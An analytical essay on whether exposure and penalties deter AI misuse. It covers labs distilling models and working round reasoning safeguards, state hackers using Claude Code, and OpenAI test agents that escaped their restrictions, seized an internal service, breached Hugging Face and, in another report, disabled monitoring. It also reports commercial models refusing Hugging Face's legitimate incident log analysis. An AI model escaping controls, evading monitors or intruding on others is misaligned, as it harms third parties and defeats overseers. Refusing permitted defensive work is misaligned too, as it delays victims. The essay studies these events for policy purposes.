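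In November the Commerce Department added Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to its export blacklist. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as a suspected risk of diverting advanced chips to China, so the listing wasn't a penalty for distillation. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and plans to contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

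A new rule on overseas data centres may hurt the labs more. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries instead of importing them. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide such chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

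The chip restrictions can reduce what Chinese labs are able to do, but they give the labs little reason to stop distilling, because they apply equally to companies that copy American models and companies that never have. As in the model by Baliga and colleagues, a penalty that falls equally on the guilty and the innocent does not deter. A lab that can't avoid the restrictions by behaving well may even distil more, because copying a model saves computing power. Sanctions for distillation would give labs more reason to stop only if stopping got them off the sanctions list.

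### Better safeguards and easier targets

Technical safeguards seem to have changed the labs' behaviour more than accusations did. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic, the filters degraded the attack so much that Zhipu eventually gave up. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, and to another American company's leading model, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards.

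This case shows both deterrence by denial and displacement. Zhipu used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic therefore protected its best model, but the benefit depends on how much worse the substitutes were. A company that measured only attacks on its own best model would miss the displacement and record a complete success.

Reuters reported similar effects in November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with Z.ai said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, its next major model, which Z.ai had planned to release that month. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. The source also said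 that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes, so Moonshot might have tried them anyway.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a lab that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame American restrictions. But the sources know the Chinese companies, and what they say agrees with Anthropic's account of Zhipu. A delay of several months would hurt a lab, even if it later found another model to copy.

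Distillers also keep looking for ways around the safeguards. Reasoning is especially valuable for training, so Anthropic gave customers a coded reference to Claude's full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot saved the reference, started a new session and got Claude to convert it back into the reasoning text. Another lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but as with jailbreaks, a few successes were enough, and the lab used those techniques in a larger campaign.

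NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the stolen material is worth less. This could work even when a company can't keep a distiller out. But it would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. They could appeal if their accounts were closed, but they may never notice slightly worse answers. Distillers might be more likely to notice, because the agencies say distillers already test answers for such countermeasures.

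The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they detect. Sharing would help with campaigns spread across several services. It would do less to reduce displacement unless companies also strengthened their weaker models, because a lab needs only one sufficiently good source.

### Spying through AI accounts

State hackers have less reason than companies to care about a ban or a public accusation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had bypassed the safeguards of its programming tool, Claude Code, and used it against about 30 companies and government agencies. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) calls this the first known large cyber campaign with minimal human involvement.

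Anthropic attributed the campaign to a suspected state-sponsored group. It said that by September 2026 the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now does much of what the original hackers had to build. Anthropic does not say in its summary of these trends whether those hackers came back, but even if the ban stopped them permanently, other people were still using their method.

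The September report also covers a Russian-linked group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. The group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests to their own servers. They also stole the software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

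Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker with the nickname "JackPoterz" and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting about a group called Midnight Blizzard. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Microsoft had investigated the hotel attacks separately and linked them to part of the same group. Microsoft's finding makes the attribution more convincing because the two companies had different evidence. Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do, while Microsoft had studied how they delivered the malicious software.

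Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, improved its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and partners where appropriate. It does not report an arrest or say whether the operators tried to return. Midnight Blizzard is also known as Cozy Bear, the group whose members Dutch agents had watched through a security camera. Its sponsor has not given up despite years of exposure, although nobody knows how much more it would have done otherwise.

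AI may also make exposure less disruptive for hackers. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. Bouwman and colleagues had already found that the technical signs of an attack are usually published too late to force hackers to replace their tools. If an agent can make the replacements, publication should disrupt hackers even less. But GTG-20006 relied on Claude to rewrite its malware, so losing access should have slowed the group down until it found another model.

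Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the help hackers can get from them. That fits the account of Zhipu. But the comparison with older models isn't fair, because hackers had much less opportunity to misuse Fable and Mythos between December and August. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026 and limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

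### Other providers' reports

Google has reported repeatedly on state hackers who use its Gemini models. In November 2025 it wrote that groups from North Korea, Iran and China "continue to misuse Gemini" at every stage of their operations. Early in 2026 it again reported that government-backed groups were using language models to do research, choose targets and write deceptive emails. Hackers working for the same governments therefore kept using AI after earlier reports had exposed the practice. They may have been different people, and some may have been using new accounts after a ban.

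The latest edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared on 16 November and covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, a news story for The Hill, that attackers now use autonomous AI systems to scan software updates, work out which flaw an update fixes and build an attack on computers that haven't installed it. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that the methods are not groundbreaking but that AI makes them much faster and lets them reach more targets. This is a reason to install updates faster, which protects a company whoever the attacker is.

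OpenAI's reports are more often about propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) reports that the company banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles.

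OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI saw evidence connecting the Russian campaign to an organisation reported to be a successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, but did not attribute the campaign to it outright. It did not identify the people or organisations behind the Iranian campaign.

The Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which helped expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). These records gave investigators the operators' own account of what they had done. Surprisingly, people running a secret campaign gave this information to an American company. They may not have expected anyone to read it, or may not have cared.

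The bans probably did limited damage, because the employees in Latin America wrote much of the research centre's published material themselves and could continue without ChatGPT. OpenAI had also banned another set of Russian accounts in August, as Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The October bans show that publicity about the August bans had not persuaded every Russian propagandist to avoid ChatGPT, although the operators banned in October may have been a different group and may not have known about the earlier bans.

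### What the reports leave out

Companies can report only the misuse they detect. Suppose 1,000 careless and 1,000 careful people misuse a model, and the provider catches 80% of the careless and 5% of the careful. About 94% of the people it catches would be careless, compared with half of all those who misused the model. A reader of the provider's report might wrongly conclude that most offenders make obvious mistakes and are easy to trace.

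Companies then choose which of these cases to publish, and their choices may bias the picture in the other direction. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Martin points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Readers of a report full of spies and organised criminals may therefore learn little about the more numerous ordinary users whom a warning or a ban might deter most easily.

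AI companies' abuse reports don't cover misuse of open-weight models on private computers unless a victim or another investigator discovers it. Lawfare notes that Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign of 2025 only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform, and that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack used new AI abilities. If bans drove attackers to open-weight models, the companies would report less abuse even though the attacks continued.

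Distillation reports may also be selective in which copiers they identify. Anthropic emphasises Chinese labs, while Google described frequent attempts to copy its models by researchers and by private companies around the world. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab has to disguise its access, which is itself a warning sign. An American or European company that copied Claude through a normal paid account might attract less attention.

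The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the company's November findings alongside a security product it sells. These interests don't make the findings false, and some findings are embarrassing to the companies, such as Anthropic's admission that Russian spies used Claude to steal military technology. But claims that favour the company making them deserve extra caution, including Anthropic's claim that its safeguards made Zhipu give up.

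Too much suspicion could also discourage companies from sharing what they find. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that headlines would blame Claude for the attacks without mentioning that the public knew about them only because Anthropic had investigated. Martin quotes his view that companies will stop sharing such information unless governments encourage or require it.

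If governments did require reporting, a few standard figures would be more useful than additional case studies. Companies could report how many banned actors they later detected again, how long each took to return, and how much traffic they attributed to each over fixed periods. For distillation, they could also include labs they had identified but not yet named. A company about to expose several labs could name them in random order, a few months apart, and compare traffic from the named and unnamed labs in the meantime. Any improvement in detection would affect both groups alike, so a difference between them would be much better evidence of whether naming works.

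## Incidents reconstructed after the harm

An abuse report usually gives only the provider's side of a case. After the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim and the company responsible both published detailed accounts, so outsiders can compare what each knew and when.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities and tried to keep the agents off the open internet. The agents got around the restrictions, inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the exercises, and broke in to look for them.

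| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
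| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had a record of what the intruders did on its systems. While shutting them out, it also recovered some of their logs from an outside computer they had used as a base. It later matched the two records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

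This evidence showed that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it was or who was running it. The main model was an unreleased research prototype, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) assumed that the attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one. A model fingerprint would not have helped, because nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the prototype for comparison.

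OpenAI knew which models it was testing and had records of their runs, but had not connected them with Hugging Face. After the alert on 19 July, its investigators found an account at another company where the agents had stored files. The files included login credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. It had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

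The companies made the connection a week after the attack ended, and they were partly lucky. The alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice. Also, a criminal who found a victim's credentials in his own files would not have written to the victim. The tracing protocol by Chocron and colleagues might have helped, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

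### Safeguards that hindered the victim

Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse its logs because they had too many entries for people to read quickly. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

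The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. It estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Filters that block an attacker's requests can therefore also slow down the people trying to identify an attacker. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards, and advises other companies to have a capable model ready before they need it. Providers could also give vetted security teams more permissive access, but they would have to vet the teams in advance, because a company under attack can't wait for someone to check its documents. In Hugging Face's case, the agents spread through its systems over a weekend.

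### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before 9 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal software service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July a second alert led to the discovery that agents had taken control of that service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next day.

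OpenAI now uses more AI monitors to read its models' reasoning and actions during tests. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment knowing what to look for. Staff had also investigated both earlier alerts, and the tests had still continued or resumed, so detection wasn't the only problem. A more important change may be the new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

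Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis of only the events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page study therefore did not cover the decisions that followed the two earlier alerts, and those decisions matter most for judging whether OpenAI was careless.

### Consequences for OpenAI

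No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The threat of punishment could therefore have prevented the attack only by making OpenAI more careful when testing its models.

Computer-crime laws are poorly suited to that purpose. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mainly targets people who intentionally break into computers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under it when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 law too, because it is unclear whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that causes such harm is an offence.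 Schneier on Security asked in August why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the internet and led to its author's conviction.

State governments have done more. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. Delaware had also issued one by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). An AI safety group also sued the company (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

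California filed the most serious case on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of testing models without proper safeguards when it knew they were dangerous. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation.

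The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting each incident as one violation would make the penalty about $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, but counting each misled customer would make it $2.5 billion if there were a million of them.

OpenAI stopped work on the prototype on 25 July and said in August that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Both decisions came before the lawsuits, but OpenAI was already under pressure from customers, researchers and, by August, state governments. It also had its own reasons to act, because the agents had attacked its systems too, so it is impossible to tell from this case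 how much the prospect of a penalty contributed.

The lawsuit might also discourage openness. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports, including one from October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Developers that expect prosecutors to quote their reports may publish less. But California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give a full account of its incidents. A legal duty to report incidents would make staying silent less advantageous, provided regulators could discover and punish failures to report.

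### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself (DW). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse-detection systems flagged the account and staff investigated signs of possible violent intentions.

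About a dozen OpenAI employees debated telling the police and decided not to, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Fortune (2026). Seek Your Sounds reports that the company's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI judged that her messages didn't meet this standard.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the police announced her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). This suggests that the company's records had enough information to link her to the second account, but its systems for catching banned users missed it. An identity check at sign-up might have exposed the second account.

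A penalty could not have deterred someone who was prepared to die. To prevent the shooting, OpenAI would have had to report the account, and the police would have had to take the report seriously, find her and have legal grounds to do something useful, such as removing any guns from the home. Their intervention would also have had to last, since the shooting took place almost eight months after the ban. A report would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack, but nobody can say how likely they would have been to succeed.

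Lowering the threshold for reporting would lead providers to report many harmless people to the police. Suppose a provider bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and five of the owners later attack someone. If the provider reported every account, the police would receive the names of 999 harmless people for every attacker. If it reported only the 100 most worrying accounts, it might include three of the five attackers. The police would then have 97 harmless people to check and would not hear about the other two attackers.

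These figures are invented, but novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress do all write about violence. OpenAI cited the distress of an unexpected police visit as one reason to avoid excessive reporting. Some people might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it could have persuaded to seek help.

### Rules on warning the police

Company policy has changed faster than the law. Within about two weeks of the shooting, OpenAI said it had changed its rules so that it would now report the shooter's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised further steps in response to the Canadian government's concerns. But a company can reverse a voluntary policy, and OpenAI's policy doesn't bind its competitors.

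British Columbia Premier David Eby called for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies. In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026)).

That month the province and the local school board also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had apologised in April for not alerting the police. The claims rely on Californian law. The case centres on a duty to warn the police, which Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out no court has yet applied to an AI company. Since a 1976 decision, California's courts have required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, an AI provider may have only an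 email address and some alarming messages.

American law generally allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose a user's messages in a life-threatening emergency. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty covers private chatbot conversations.

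Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable without seeing what the shooter wrote. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### Chatbot records in court

Chatbot records are more often useful for prosecuting a crime than for preventing it. In several well-known cases, investigators found the records on the suspect's own device. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The evidence from his devices included a picture of a burning city that he had made with ChatGPT months earlier. The same year, police in Missouri investigated a student over the vandalism of 17 cars and found a conversation on his phone in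 which he had discussed the damage with ChatGPT.

Prosecutions for AI-made sexual images have followed a similar pattern. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make sexual images of children. After Instagram reported his account, investigators found images on his laptop, along with the instructions he had allegedly used to make them.

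In Britain, Hugh Nelson received an 18-year sentence in 2024 for offences that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of real children into sexual images. He had offered in an online chatroom to make images for an undercover police officer. Neither investigation depended on a watermark or on a report from an AI provider.

Evidence from a provider can help when investigators don't yet have a suspect. In 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. An administrator of a website for child sexual abuse material had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts with the agent. The prompts were harmless but distinctive enough for OpenAI to search for. OpenAI supplied some data, but investigators had already identified the suspect from personal details he had given the agent.

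A phone can contain conversations with many AI services, and a laptop may show what someone did with an open-weight model, but police generally need a suspect before they can search either. A provider can search all its accounts for a distinctive phrase, and its copy of a conversation may survive even if the suspect destroys the phone. Whichever records they use, prosecutors still have to show who was typing.

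These cases are weak evidence for deterrence. People who discuss a crime with a chatbot on their own phone probably don't expect anyone else to read the conversation. Publicity about such prosecutions might change that expectation, but it might also lead offenders to delete their conversations or run a model on their own computers.

### The anthrax letters

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows how hard attribution can be even when the government spares almost no effort. That September and October, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and its partners conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents.

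Investigators first focused on the wrong man, the scientist Steven Hatfill, whom Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. The government never charged him, and in 2008 it agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. A public accusation can be a severe penalty, and Hatfill suffered it without a trial.

Genetic evidence later pointed elsewhere. All the letters contained the same laboratory strain of anthrax. Many laboratories had that strain, but a few of the bacteria in the letters formed unusual-looking colonies. Scientists traced these differences to particular mutations and tested for four of them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the strain. Eight samples had all four mutations, and according to the FBI, all eight came originally from one flask at an army research institute in Maryland.

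The flask was in the care of Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had helped the FBI with the investigation. More than 100 people may have had access to its contents, so investigators used other evidence to narrow the list, including Ivins's late hours in the laboratory before the letters were posted. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department named him as the culprit the following week, almost seven years after the attacks, and closed the case in 2010 without a trial.

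In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council published a review of the science, done at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's culture. The sample collection was also imperfect, partly because investigators relied on laboratories to submit their own samples, and a guilty scientist could have sent a misleading one. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the lack of a thorough statistical analysis of how much weight a match deserved.

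The committee did not find that Ivins was innocent, and it did not assess the rest of the case against him. The Justice Department maintained that the evidence as a whole proved his guilt. But a government relying mainly on the genetics would have found it hard to decide whether to retaliate against a foreign state. Genetic engineering attribution would not have helped, because the strain was natural.

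### Counting the people who held back

Nobody can tell from this case whether the investigation deterred later attackers. The 2001 anthrax letters are the only ones known to have killed anyone in the United States, and an attack that rare could easily not happen again for decades, whatever the FBI did.

The other reports also begin with a harm, so they leave out anyone who considered something similar and decided against it. They may also leave out harms that investigators never traced to AI. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had not compared their evidence, the intrusion might have remained attributed to an unknown AI system.

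Even a provider such as OpenAI would find it hard to count the attacks its new reporting policy deters. Someone who hears that ChatGPT may alert the police could give up a planned attack, keep planning it without mentioning it to ChatGPT, or switch to an open-weight model. OpenAI would see the violent messages stop in all three cases. If a provider introduced such a policy at different times in different countries, comparing those countries could show whether the policy leads people to send fewer threats. Mass shootings are too rare for the same comparison to show reliably whether it prevents any.
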